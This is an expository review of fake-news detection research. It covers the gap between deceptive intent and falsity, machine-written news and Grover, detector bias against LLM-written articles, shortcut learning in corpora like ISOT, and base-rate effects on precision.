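Wanting to persuade people is different from wanting to deceive them. Suppose two people sell the same supplement as a cure for arthritis, one sincerely believing that it works and the other knowing that it is chalk. Both want readers to buy it and could publish the same article, but only the second is lying. Most of the intents in MALINT and DM-INTER are aims to persuade, such as turning readers against the government or against vaccines. Someone can have these aims and believe every word they write.

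The most relevant evidence on whether wording reveals belief is still the near-chance result from Velutharambath and colleagues, although it doesn't come from news.

A model that sees only an article's text can't always tell whether the author meant to deceive, however much it is trained. If 100 people publish the same article about a supplement and 70 of them know it is false, the correct score for every copy is 0.7. Because the model gives every copy the same score, any threshold will either clear the 70 liars or accuse the 30 people who believed the article. The correct score is much closer to 1 for an eyewitness account of a fire that never happened, because hardly anyone could write one honestly. But knowing that there was no fire requires information from outside the article.

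Outside evidence can help to separate the liars from the believers, though some kinds are much stronger than others:

| Evidence | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The site repeats a claim after seeing proof that it is false | The author knows it is false or doesn't care | The author distrusts the proof |
| The author earns money if readers believe the story | A motive to deceive | Sincere sellers earn money too |
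| A government pays for the site | A motive, and whose interests the story serves | The writers agree with that government |
| Private messages in which the author admits inventing the story | The author knew it was false | The messages are forged or a joke |

Only the last kind of evidence bears directly on what the author believed. Repeated conduct is weaker evidence of lying than it looks, because the incidents aren't independent. A stubborn believer will ignore the tenth correction for the same reason as the first. A financial motive is weaker still, although it can help to explain a lie that has already been established. An internal investigation and his own admission established that Jayson Blair had lied.

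The MALINT team used some evidence about publishers. Experts rated each source before annotation began, and their guidelines class all sites financed by the Kremlin as unreliable. The team then hid the ratings from the annotators, which was sensible because the annotators might otherwise have labelled the publisher instead of the article. But this also meant that the annotators judged each article's intent without the team's notes on who funded it.

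An article can sometimes contain evidence of what its author knew. If it links to a police statement and then misreports it, the author has probably read the statement. The simulated creators in DeceptionDecoded also had their source, since GPT-4o had the reference article when it wrote the distorted captions. In the Millbrook example, where a reporter left out an arrest to make readers blame a hostel, a link to the police statement would suggest that the reporter knew about the arrest. A program could look for articles that contradict their own sources, or leave out something important from them, and pass these to an editor. The editor could then ask the writer whether they had misread the source.

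## News written or rewritten by language models

Detectors that rely on style work only if honest and dishonest publishers write differently. Language models make this less likely, because a local newspaper and a hoax site can now use the same model and get equally polished prose. A detector may still recognise the model's style, but that style is now weak evidence of who is using the model.

### Grover

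Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built a model called Grover to study machine-written propaganda before it became common. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites. Grover can write an article from a site's name, a date and a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". It can also invent an author and improve the headline.

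Crowd workers rated whether articles seemed to come from a trustworthy source, on a scale from 1 to 3, with 3 the most trustworthy. Articles from propaganda sites averaged 2.19. Grover's versions of them read more like news and averaged 2.42, though they were no more honest.

The team then turned Grover into a detector by training it on 5,000 articles it had generated and 5,000 written by people. It classified 92% of new articles correctly. The best other detector reached 73% according to the paper's summary, or 70% according to its results table. Grover was less accurate when it had trained on few articles from the version of Grover that generated the test articles. With 256 or fewer, its accuracy was about 50%, or about 78% if it also trained on articles from a smaller version.

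Part of Grover's success comes from how it picks words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, then draws one at random from only the likeliest candidates, which might cover 96% of the total probability. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of being among Grover's candidates, the chance that all the words in a 100-word passage are among them is 0.96^100, or 1.7%. A long text without a single unlikely word therefore probably came from a machine. This clue would be present whether the text was true or false.

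Zellers and colleagues define fake news as news "designed to intentionally deceive", but their detector labeled articles only as "human" or "machine". For the test, their language model Grover generated new text for real news articles from April 2019. The labels did not depend on whether this text was true, and nobody was using it to deceive readers. A false vaccine story written by hand by a propagandist would have been correctly labeled "human", and an accurate automated stock report "machine". They acknowledge that machines can write truthful news too, and want people to review the articles such detectors flag.

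### Authorship, falsity and intent

Grover's test treats three questions as one: whether a machine wrote an article, whether it is false, and whether someone meant it to deceive. These examples show how the answers can differ:

| Machine-written? | False? | Meant to deceive? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | An accurate automated weather report |
| Yes | Yes | No | A local news story with an invented quotation that the editor missed |
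| Yes | No | Yes | A model's version of the Millbrook burglary story, leaving out the arrest on the publisher's instructions |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An invented vaccine scandal that a hoax site ordered from a model |
| No | Yes | No | A reporter's story that repeats a mistyped police figure |
| No | Yes | Yes | One of Jayson Blair's fabricated reports |

An ideal detector of machine-written text would flag the first four articles and pass the last two. A perfect fact-checker would flag every article except the weather report and the burglary story. Neither would flag exactly the three articles meant to deceive readers.

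The model gains nothing from any of these stories, so the relevant intent is that of the person who requested the article or decided to publish it.

### True and false sentences from the same model

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether a detector could separate honest from dishonest uses of one model, Grover. They gave Grover articles from CNN and had it answer a question about each in one sentence. In a story about Argentina's tax on grain exports, Grover correctly answered that farmers said the tax was hurting them. When asked who had appealed for dialogue and respect, it named an opponent of the president instead of the president herself.

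People discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. The true answers represented what an honest user would keep after checking the model's output, and the false ones what a dishonest user would keep. The detector, a version of Grover trained on examples of both, then had to tell them apart.

In another experiment, the team reversed the meaning of a few statements in *New York Times* articles. They also ran tests in which the detector only had to recognise machine-written text:

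| What the detector had to separate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True and false sentences by Grover, added to CNN articles | 71% |
| Original articles and ones with two altered statements | 53% |
| Original articles and ones with ten altered statements | 65% |
| Sentences by Grover and by people, added to CNN articles | 83% |
| Human-written articles and ones with a single machine-written sentence | 95% |
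| Whole articles by people and by a machine | 94% |

The two tests are most fairly compared on CNN articles, where accuracy was 83% for authorship and 71% for truth. The 71% is partly due to length, because an answer counted as false if any part of it was wrong, so false answers tended to be longer. A program that used only length was right 56% of the time, and the detector's accuracy fell to 62% on short false answers.

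The tests with altered statements provide less evidence about machine writing, because people had written nearly every word of those articles. They do show that a small falsehood changes an article's style very little. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since only 60% of the altered articles that human judges missed had changed in meaning.

Looking things up helped much more than studying the style. One volunteer who judged the CNN sentences unaided had an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71, while another who could consult outside sources reached 0.84. Each condition had only one person, but outside evidence also helped detectors a great deal on LiveFact's claims, which were all machine-written.

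Schuster and colleagues argue that machine-written lies may be harder to detect than human ones, because people write differently when they lie and a model does not. Velutharambath and colleagues' near-chance results on human deception make the claim about people look doubtful. The claim about models fits the experiment, but Grover's false sentences were errors that the dishonest user only selected. A careless editor could have published the same sentences by accident.

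A model instructed to mislead might leave more signs of it in the text. In DeceptionDecoded, the same model wrote both the misleading and the faithful captions, and Wu and colleagues found that detectors tested on it often relied on shallow cues such as a polished style.

### When detectors flag honest machine-written news

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found that training a detector on machine-written fakes can make it flag true articles too. They took articles from FakeNewsNet, had ChatGPT write new fakes based on the existing ones, and trained detectors on human-written true news and on both human-written and machine-written fakes.

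One detector, a large version of RoBERTa, recognised 99.9% of the fake articles written by ChatGPT and 78% of those written by people. But it classified only 24% of true articles as true after ChatGPT had reworded them. All the machine-written articles in its training data were fake, so it had learned to treat machine writing as a sign that an article was fake.

Machine authorship may once have been a useful warning sign of fake news. Su and colleagues cite a study by Hanley and Durumeric in which the number of machine-written articles grew by 342% on misinformation sites between January 2022 and April 2023, compared with 79% on mainstream sites. The sign becomes less useful as more honest publishers use the same tools.

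Two members of the team followed this up by varying the training data. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, report how often the same kind of RoBERTa model classified celebrity articles correctly:

| True articles in training | Fake articles in training | True, by people | True, by machine | Fake, by people | Fake, by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
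| All by people | All by people | 84% | 80% | 78% | 85% |
| All by people | One-third by machine | 77% | 22% | 80% | 99.6% |
| All by people | All by machine | 98% | 20% | 12% | 99.8% |
| Half by machine | Half by machine | 67% | 87% | 84% | 99.3% |
| All by machine | All by people | 29% | 95% | 92% | 4% |

The detector trained without machine-written news treated it much like human-written news. The bias appeared when a third of the fake articles in the training data, and none of the true ones, were machine-written. When the mix was reversed (last row), the detector labelled nearly all the machine-written fakes as true. The other four types of model showed the same bias when a third of the fakes were machine-written, though some less strongly.

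The detector in the first row could separate true from false articles written by the same model, which seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that ChatGPT produced the two kinds of article in different ways. It made the true ones by rewording finished articles and the fakes by inventing stories from headlines and summaries, and the fakes came out shorter. A detector can learn such differences without assessing whether an article is true. In Schuster and colleagues' test, Grover produced the true and false sentences in the same way.

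*Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) also contradicts the first row, stating that methods designed for human-written fakes do significantly worse on machine-written ones. The result probably depends on which model wrote the fakes and how. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since 2023, so a detector trained on its old articles may recognise newer ones much less often.

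### Adding true machine-written articles

The simplest remedy for the bias is to add true machine-written articles to the training data. When Su, Zhuo and colleagues did this, the share of such articles that RoBERTa correctly labelled as true rose from 24% to 91%. The share of human-written fakes it detected also rose, from 78% to 84%.

Their comparison leaves out true articles written by people, and accuracy seems to drop on those. In Su, Cardie and Nakov's experiments where half the fake articles were machine-written, replacing half of the true human-written training articles with true machine-written ones raised accuracy on true machine-written news from 19% to 87%. It also lowered accuracy on true human-written news from 81% to 67%, so a third of those articles would be wrongly flagged as fake.

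They recommend training only on human-written articles if nobody knows how much machine-written news the detector will have to classify. They suggest adding some machine-written articles, both real and fake, if the detector will be used on unfamiliar kinds of news, because this reduced the loss of accuracy when they moved the detector from celebrity stories to political ones.

### Teaching a detector to ignore style

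A language model can also reword an existing fake so that it sounds like reputable journalism. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) tested 13 detectors on articles that a model had restyled to make fake news look real and real news look fake. All 13 did worse, and one detector's F1 score fell by 38 points.

Their own detector, SheepDog, trains on the same story in several styles under one label:

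1. A language model rewrites each training article twice, once in a sober tone and once in a sensational one.
2. A smaller model, usually RoBERTa, scores the original and both rewrites.
3. Training penalises wrong scores for the original, as usual, and also penalises any difference between its score and those of the rewrites.
4. The language model picks reasons why each fake is fake from a fixed list, such as a lack of credible sources, and the smaller model learns to predict them.

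The penalty for differing scores is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one version has probabilities p for "fake" and "genuine" and the other has probabilities q, it is:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

If the model scores two versions of an article 0.9 and 0.6 for "fake", the penalty is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. If both scores are 0.9, the penalty is zero. Since only the style differs between versions, the model can reduce the penalty by giving style less weight.

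The table compares SheepDog's F1 with that of an ordinary RoBERTa:

| Corpus | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, reworded | SheepDog, original articles | SheepDog, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87 | 76 | 88 | 81 |
| GossipCop | 74 | 71 | 76 | 74 |
| Rashkin and colleagues' corpus | 82 | 52 | 93 | 86 |

The rewrites account for nearly all of the improvement. SheepDog's score on reworded articles from Rashkin and colleagues' corpus fell from 86 to 53 without them, but only to 85 without the list of reasons. The method also works when different models rewrite the training and test articles. GPT-3.5 normally rewrote both, but the score was still 82 when Llama 2 rewrote the training articles.

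It is less clear what SheepDog uses in place of style. It may use topic, which rewording doesn't change. Torabi Asr and Taboada thought topic had helped their own classifier, which was trained on Rashkin and colleagues' corpus.

Zhou and Zafarani hoped that style would reveal an author's wish to mislead. If it does, training SheepDog to ignore style removes those signs of intent along with the misleading cues. This is probably worthwhile, since the evidence for such a style is weak, but it makes the detector's predictions depend less on intent and more on subject matter or falsity.

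### How much news machines write

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, classed about 5% of them as wholly written by machine and another 4% as partly written by machine.

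Pangram's developers helped write the paper, but false alarms probably explain little of the result. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly any journalists used language models. At that rate, about 190 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes. In a sample, GPTZero, a more conservative rival detector, gave the same label to only 78% of the articles Pangram labeled "machine", so the true share could be somewhat lower.

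The use of AI varied widely. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% in larger ones. It flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven authors disclosed that they had used AI.

A detector with the bias that Su and colleagues found would therefore harm small and Spanish-language newspapers most. If its error rate on their articles were the same as on celebrity news, it would wrongly flag as fake more than three-quarters of their accurate machine-written articles.

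Machine authorship is some evidence of inaccuracy. Russell and colleagues checked 100 machine-written and 100 human-written articles by hand. They found invented or incorrect claims, including made-up quotations and wrong statistics, in 41 of the machine-written articles and 5 of the human-written ones. They draw no conclusions about intent, and careless editing could account for all the errors.

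These figures roughly show how well a detector of machine-written text would work as a detector of false news. Of 1,000 newspaper articles, about 52 would be written by machine, 21 of them with a false claim, and 908 by people, 45 of them with a false claim, leaving aside articles of mixed authorship. A detector that flagged all the machine-written articles and no others would have a precision of 41% and a recall of 32%. It would miss most of the articles with false claims because people write so much more of the news.

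### What readers can tell

In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated articles on two scales, one from human to machine and one from legitimate to fake. Over 2,318 judgements, they could not reliably tell machine-written from human-written text, even when the machine-written text came from small models. People who said they knew the subject judged more accurately, but political views made no significant difference.

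They seem to be better at judging truth than authorship. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) gives these accuracies for machine-written articles:

| Machine-written articles | Recognised as machine-written | Correctly judged true or fake |
|---|---|---|
| True | 45% | 66% |
| Fake | 59% | 75% |

Participants were more likely to think a machine had written an article if it was fake. They may have associated fake news with machine writing, as the biased detectors did, or the fakes may have been more clumsily written.

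Loth and colleagues conclude that readers can't be expected to spot machine-written news, and recommend cryptographic records of where content comes from. Such a record could show which newspaper published an article and whether the newspaper had used a model. An editor would still have to check the claims and ask whoever approved the article what they knew.

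## What high accuracy scores measure

Many papers report fake news detectors that are 98 or 99% accurate, but similar detectors often do little better than guessing on articles from other sources. Both results can be correct because the test set is usually a random sample of the corpus, with the same publishers, period and topics as the training articles. A detector can score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the labels in one corpus but has no bearing on truth or deception. The shortcut works just as well on the test articles, so the score doesn't reveal it.

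### The ISOT audit

Scores are especially high on ISOT, the corpus that pairs Reuters articles with articles from flagged websites. In a September 2026 audit, Verma removed possible shortcuts one at a time to see how much each contributed to the scores.

In the first test, a logistic regression received only each article's subject label. It classified every test article correctly because genuine articles have one of two labels and fake articles have one of six others.

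Verma then dropped the subject label and gave the program the headlines and text. Two other leaks remained. The name "Reuters" appears in nearly every genuine article but only 0.04% of the fake ones. Also, 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy among the training articles, so the program could get them right by memorising the copies.

| What the program received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject label only | 1.000 |
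| Headline and text | 0.9935 |
| Headline and text, without "Reuters" | 0.9886 |
| Headline and text, without duplicate articles | 0.9865 |
| Headline and text, without either | 0.9814 |

Removing both leaks lowered the score by only 0.012, so something else in the text must predict the labels. It isn't limited to a handful of words, because F1 was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights. It is also easy to learn, since 543 training articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933.

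The strongest signs of a genuine article included "said" and the names of weekdays. The strongest signs of a fake included "video", "featured image" and "Getty" (a picture agency). These words come from Reuters' writing style and from the way websites lay out pages and credit pictures.

### New topics and a new base rate

Verma made the test harder by using the subject labels to separate the training and test articles by topic. The programs trained on Reuters stories about politics and on fakes with three of the six labels, and were then tested on Reuters world news and on fakes with the other three.

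The table compares the best of four linear classifiers with DistilBERT. The last two rows follow from the published figures. "Validation" is a third set of articles, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. Here the validation articles covered the same topics as the training articles.

| | Linear classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1 in the ordinary test | 0.991 | 0.999 |
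| F1 on validation articles | 0.993 | 0.9995 |
| F1 on new topics | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| F1 on new topics, with the original base rate | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| Fake articles flagged, new topics | 95% | 99.9% |
| Genuine articles flagged, new topics | 5.5% | 77% |

DistilBERT did better than the other model in the ordinary test but far worse on new topics, a drop that its near-perfect validation score did not predict. Its average on new topics over five runs with different random seeds was also 0.26, so the low score was not the result of one unlucky run.

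Part of both drops comes from the base rate. Fakes made up 46% of the articles in the ordinary test but only 12% in the topic test, and a lower share of fakes by itself reduces precision and therefore F1. Verma corrected for this by repeatedly drawing smaller random samples of the genuine test articles, so that fakes again made up 46%.

With this correction, the linear classifier's F1 rose from 0.807 to 0.943, so the base rate explains about three-quarters of the drop in its score. The rest is a real loss in performance, since the classifier flagged 5.5% of genuine articles on new topics as fake, compared with 0.6% in the ordinary test.

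For DistilBERT, the base rate explains a little over half of the drop. Its corrected score of 0.689 is only about 0.06 higher than the 0.63 a program would get by flagging every article. A better threshold would have raised its uncorrected F1 from 0.26 to 0.80, but finding that threshold requires labelled articles on the new topics, which a newsroom wouldn't have.

The topic test is still too easy in one respect, because every genuine article in both training and testing came from Reuters, and a program could still identify those articles by recognising Reuters. However, Verma acknowledges that the subject labels may also separate different websites and collection dates, so topic alone may not have caused the loss.

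Testing on later articles revealed almost nothing, though it sounds realistic. Both models kept an F1 above 0.97, presumably because Reuters and the flagged sites didn't change their habits much within the period. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) reports that a program can predict ISOT's labels far better than chance from the dates alone. The high scores on later articles are compatible with that finding, because a program that can recognise house style doesn't need the dates as a shortcut.

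### From ISOT to LIAR

Verma also trained three models on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 PolitiFact statements from LIAR. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. All three were less accurate than calling every statement real, which would be right 56% of the time.

Verma calls this the decisive test, but notes that LIAR differs from ISOT in length as well as source. LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT's articles.

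Another reason to discount the result is that models trained on ISOT would probably have done badly on LIAR even if they had learned something useful about articles. Text classifiers trained on LIAR itself reach only about 62% when the ratings are reduced to two. Thibault and colleagues had experts judge whether statements in 29 corpora contained enough information to be checked. "The senator said the earth is flat", for example, can't be checked because it doesn't name the senator. LIAR was among the corpora in which more than a quarter of the statements may be impossible to assess, even with a web search.

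Comparing corpora of articles is more informative. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* compares ISOT, NELA-GT and other collections, and concludes that performance depends strongly on the biases of each corpus. Similarly, the classifiers built by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues did not transfer between commissioned fakes and celebrity gossip.

### Why better training can't fix the corpus

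Suppose that every label in ISOT is right, so that all the articles from flagged sites are deceptive and all the Reuters articles are honest:

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 21,417 | 0 |
| Flagged sites | 0 | 23,481 |

A rule that flags every article not written in Reuters' style would classify this corpus perfectly, and so would a rule that flags every article whose author meant to deceive. The two rules give different results only for deceptive Reuters articles and honest articles on flagged sites, and the corpus contains neither.

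In symbols, let s be 1 for an article from a flagged site and 0 for one from Reuters, and let d be 1 for a deceptive article and 0 for an honest one. Since s = d for every article in the corpus, the two rules make the same number of errors:

errors(flag if s = 1) = errors(flag if d = 1) = 0

Training reduces errors on labelled articles, and both rules fit those articles equally well, so training doesn't favour the second rule. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Neither adding more articles from Reuters and the flagged sites nor using a larger network changes the two zeros in the table. In practice, training tends to find the rule that is easier to learn, and house style is much easier to learn than deception. Verma suggests that DistilBERT did so badly on new topics because its extra capacity let it fit the style of the training articles more closely.

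Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* that a model can score highly by recognising publishers. They used articles from the 2018 NELA-GT corpus, half from reliable websites and half from unreliable ones. In an ordinary test, the language model RoBERTa classified 96.9% correctly. They then shuffled the labels among the websites, so that a label no longer indicated whether a site was reliable, but all articles from the same site still shared a label. RoBERTa still predicted 95.0% of the labels correctly.

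With shuffled labels, a model can succeed only by learning which site has which label. The experiment doesn't prove that RoBERTa did the same with the real labels, but it does mean that a score of 97% isn't evidence that it did anything else.

*Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (2018) reports a classifier that made only 53 mistakes on nearly 12,800 articles. The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier to identify each article's publisher. It was fairly precise at that too, so they ran a new test with one satirical and one regular publisher left out of training.

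To test whether a classifier detects deception or only recognizes publishers, a corpus must include articles labeled fake and articles labeled real from the same publishers. Verma suggests collecting an outlet's retracted or corrected articles alongside its other reporting. This would help with falsity more than with intent, because a correction usually shows only that an article was wrong. Exposed frauds such as Stephen Glass's are better evidence of intent, but they are scarce. Schuster and colleagues instead had one language model write both true and false sentences, so the source did not reveal which were false.

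### Length as a shortcut

Checking every article doesn't remove all shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, July 2026) examined Ax-to-Grind, a corpus of 10,083 Urdu articles that expert journalists had verified. Its fake articles average 117 words and its genuine ones 35, because much of the genuine news is short dispatches.

Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model related to BERT, on articles from Ax-to-Grind. Its F1 was 0.93 on other articles from the same corpus. Haroon then tested it on Notri-Fact, an Urdu corpus of 13,388 articles, half of them fake, in which real and fake articles both average 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 99.7% of them fake, and its accuracy was 50%.

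(The paper gives a macro F1 of 0.005 for this test, but labelling everything fake in a balanced corpus would give about 0.33. The published figure matches the F1 for genuine articles alone.)

The model did much better in the other direction. After training on Notri-Fact, where length is a weak clue to whether an article is fake, it classified 77% of the Ax-to-Grind articles correctly.

Haroon concludes that the first model had learned to treat long articles as fake. That would explain the result, but the evidence is incomplete. Cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words lowered F1 within that corpus only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model did almost as well without most of the difference in length. Haroon didn't test the model trained on shortened articles against Notri-Fact, which would have been the most direct test. The two corpora also differ in subject matter, with more politics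 in Ax-to-Grind and more cricket and film in Notri-Fact.

The same study reports accuracies of about 50% when a model is trained on ISOT and tested on WELFake, and when the datasets are reversed. This is odd, because WELFake also includes Reuters articles, so recognising Reuters should have helped. Someone should repeat the experiment and rule out simple errors, such as swapped labels, before anyone relies on the result.

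Rumour corpora also contain shortcuts. In *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, Wu and Hooi (2022) found that in three popular corpora, many very similar posts about the same event have the same label. A program trained on some of these posts can recognise the rest. Wu and Hooi recommend keeping all the posts about an event together, in either the training data or the test data.

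### New publishers

A source-disjoint test is the most direct way to check whether a detector depends on recognising publishers. Researchers split the data by publisher, so that no publisher appears in both the training and the test data.

When Zhou and colleagues tested RoBERTa on websites left out of its training data, its accuracy fell from 96.9% to an average of 80.4%. Accuracy varied greatly with which websites they left out, from below 60% to above 90% over five random splits. RoBERTa did best on websites that resembled training websites with the same label, so it would probably do worse on a new kind of fake news site than on one similar to those it was trained on. It also made more mistakes on political news than on sport.

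*Do All Good Actors Look The Same?* (2020), which compares American and British news, also found that classifiers had trouble recognising unfamiliar unreliable sources but not unfamiliar reliable ones. A plausible reason is that professional newsrooms share many conventions, while unreliable sites differ from them in many ways.

Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, tested whether the choice of test also changes which detector comes out best. They looked for the code behind 17 published detectors and ended up with five they could use:

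- **RDEL** uses the frequencies of words and two-word sequences.
- **BTC** combines measures of style with word vectors.
- **NELA** uses only measures of style, complexity and psychology. (It shares its name with the NELA-GT corpora.)
- **CSI**, Ruchansky and colleagues' network, uses posts and the people who share them.
- **HOAX**, Tacchini and colleagues' detector, uses only who liked or shared an article.

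One study used two corpora, with each article labelled according to its publisher. The first contains about 232,000 articles that people shared on Twitter in posts about Trump or Clinton during the 2016 election. The second contains about 304,000 articles from NELA-GT. The study removed the names of news sites from the text and ran three tests, using a random split, later articles, and articles from websites absent from training.

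RDEL's AUC on NELA-GT was 0.97 with the random split but 0.72 on new websites, possibly because a website's small writing habits remain after the names are removed. The *New York Times*, for example, calls the president "Mr." NELA, the style-based classifier, lost much less on the election articles, falling from 0.80 to 0.73, and scored 0.82 on later articles. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the election articles are all about the same two people and are harder to classify. With the random split, BTC's AUC was 0.96 on NELA-GT but 0.78 on the election articles.

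The ranking also depended on the measure. On new websites in the election corpus, CSI came second by AUC and fourth by F1. It had the highest precision of the five and the lowest recall.

HOAX had the best F1 on new websites, at only 0.42. It also wrongly flagged articles from mainstream conservative sites more often than those from mainstream liberal ones, with a gap of 40 percentage points. NELA's F1 was 0.39, and its gap was 10 points. All five detectors showed some bias in this direction, although NELA's was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

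Bozarth and Budak offer two explanations. The training data contained few liberal fake news sites, so the detectors may have learned to associate conservative politics with fake news. Or some conservative mainstream outlets may have repeated false stories, in which case some of the "false alarms" correctly flagged articles that the publisher labels got wrong. Deciding between these explanations would require checking the individual articles.

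Four of the five detectors also flagged credible articles from small websites more often than those from large ones. An average score hides this problem, because large publishers supply so many of the articles.

### When fakes are rare

Even a detector with no shortcuts can raise many false alarms. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 articles and 1% of them are fake. A detector correctly classifies 99% of the fake articles and 99% of the genuine ones:

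| | Actually fake | Actually genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as fake | 99 | 99 | 198 |
| Passed as genuine | 1 | 9,801 | 9,802 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

It is 99% accurate, but half of the articles it flags are genuine. With r for recall, f for the share of genuine articles wrongly flagged and π for the base rate, the general formula is:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In a test set that is half fake, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. To reach a precision of 90% when only 1% of articles are fake, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 900 genuine articles.

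An editor who reads the 198 flagged articles instead of all 10,000 will find 99 of the 100 fakes, but a platform that deletes the flagged articles automatically would also remove 99 honest ones.

The results are much worse with the error rates from Verma's topic test. If 1% of 10,000 articles were fake, the linear classifier would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 540 genuine articles, for a precision of 15%. DistilBERT would catch nearly all 100 fakes but wrongly flag more than 7,600 genuine articles. AUC barely reflects this problem, since on new topics it was still 0.99 for the linear classifier and 0.97 for DistilBERT.

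### Checks for a sound evaluation

Verma, Zhou and colleagues, Haroon, and Bozarth and Budak recommend or demonstrate checks that would have exposed most of these problems. Many of these checks take only minutes on an ordinary computer.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Train a program on subject labels, dates or article lengths alone | It predicts the labels well |
| Train a simple word-based classifier and read its weights | It nearly matches the large model, using words unrelated to truth |
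| Train on 1 or 2% of the articles | The score is already close to its maximum |
| Look for test articles that also occur in training | There are more than a few |
| Shuffle the labels among publishers | Accuracy barely falls |
| Leave out whole publishers, using several random splits | The score drops sharply or varies widely |
| Leave out whole topics | The score drops even after correction for the base rate |
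| Test on another corpus of articles | The score is close to guessing |
| Calculate precision at a realistic base rate | Most flagged articles are genuine |
| Compare false alarms across kinds of publisher | Small outlets or one political side get more of them |

Zhou and colleagues got about 78% accuracy on FakeNewsNet headlines with a simple logistic regression, whose strongest signs of unreliable news included "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner". A BERT model that also read the articles reached only 81%. Thibault and colleagues ran a similar test with the 40 most frequent words in each corpus. Six of the eight article corpora they could test this way failed, including ISOT and Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' Celebrity corpus. FakeNewsAMT passed, so matching fake and genuine stories by topic seems to have removed this shortcut.

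Some detectors pass some of these tests. NELA keeps most of its ability to rank articles when tested on new websites and has a smaller political bias than HOAX, but its AUC of 0.73 means that it rates a genuine article as more likely to be fake than a fake one in about a quarter of pairs. The BERT-based models in *Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims* (2021) beat simpler ones on unfamiliar publishers, although every model did significantly worse there than on later articles from familiar publishers. Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa model correctly classified 80% of articles from unfamiliar websites on average, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The model trained on Notri-Fact scored 77% in a cross-corpus test on articles that journalists had checked.

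Another approach is to use features that depend less on wording. Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, trained classifiers on publisher-labelled articles from 2020 and 2021, then tested them on hand-labelled articles from Facebook. Word-based models did poorly in this test. Besides measures of style, they tried counting advertisements, external links and share buttons, which may show that a site is trying to earn money from clicks. These counts are more closely related to motive than weekday names are, but honest news sites also need advertising.
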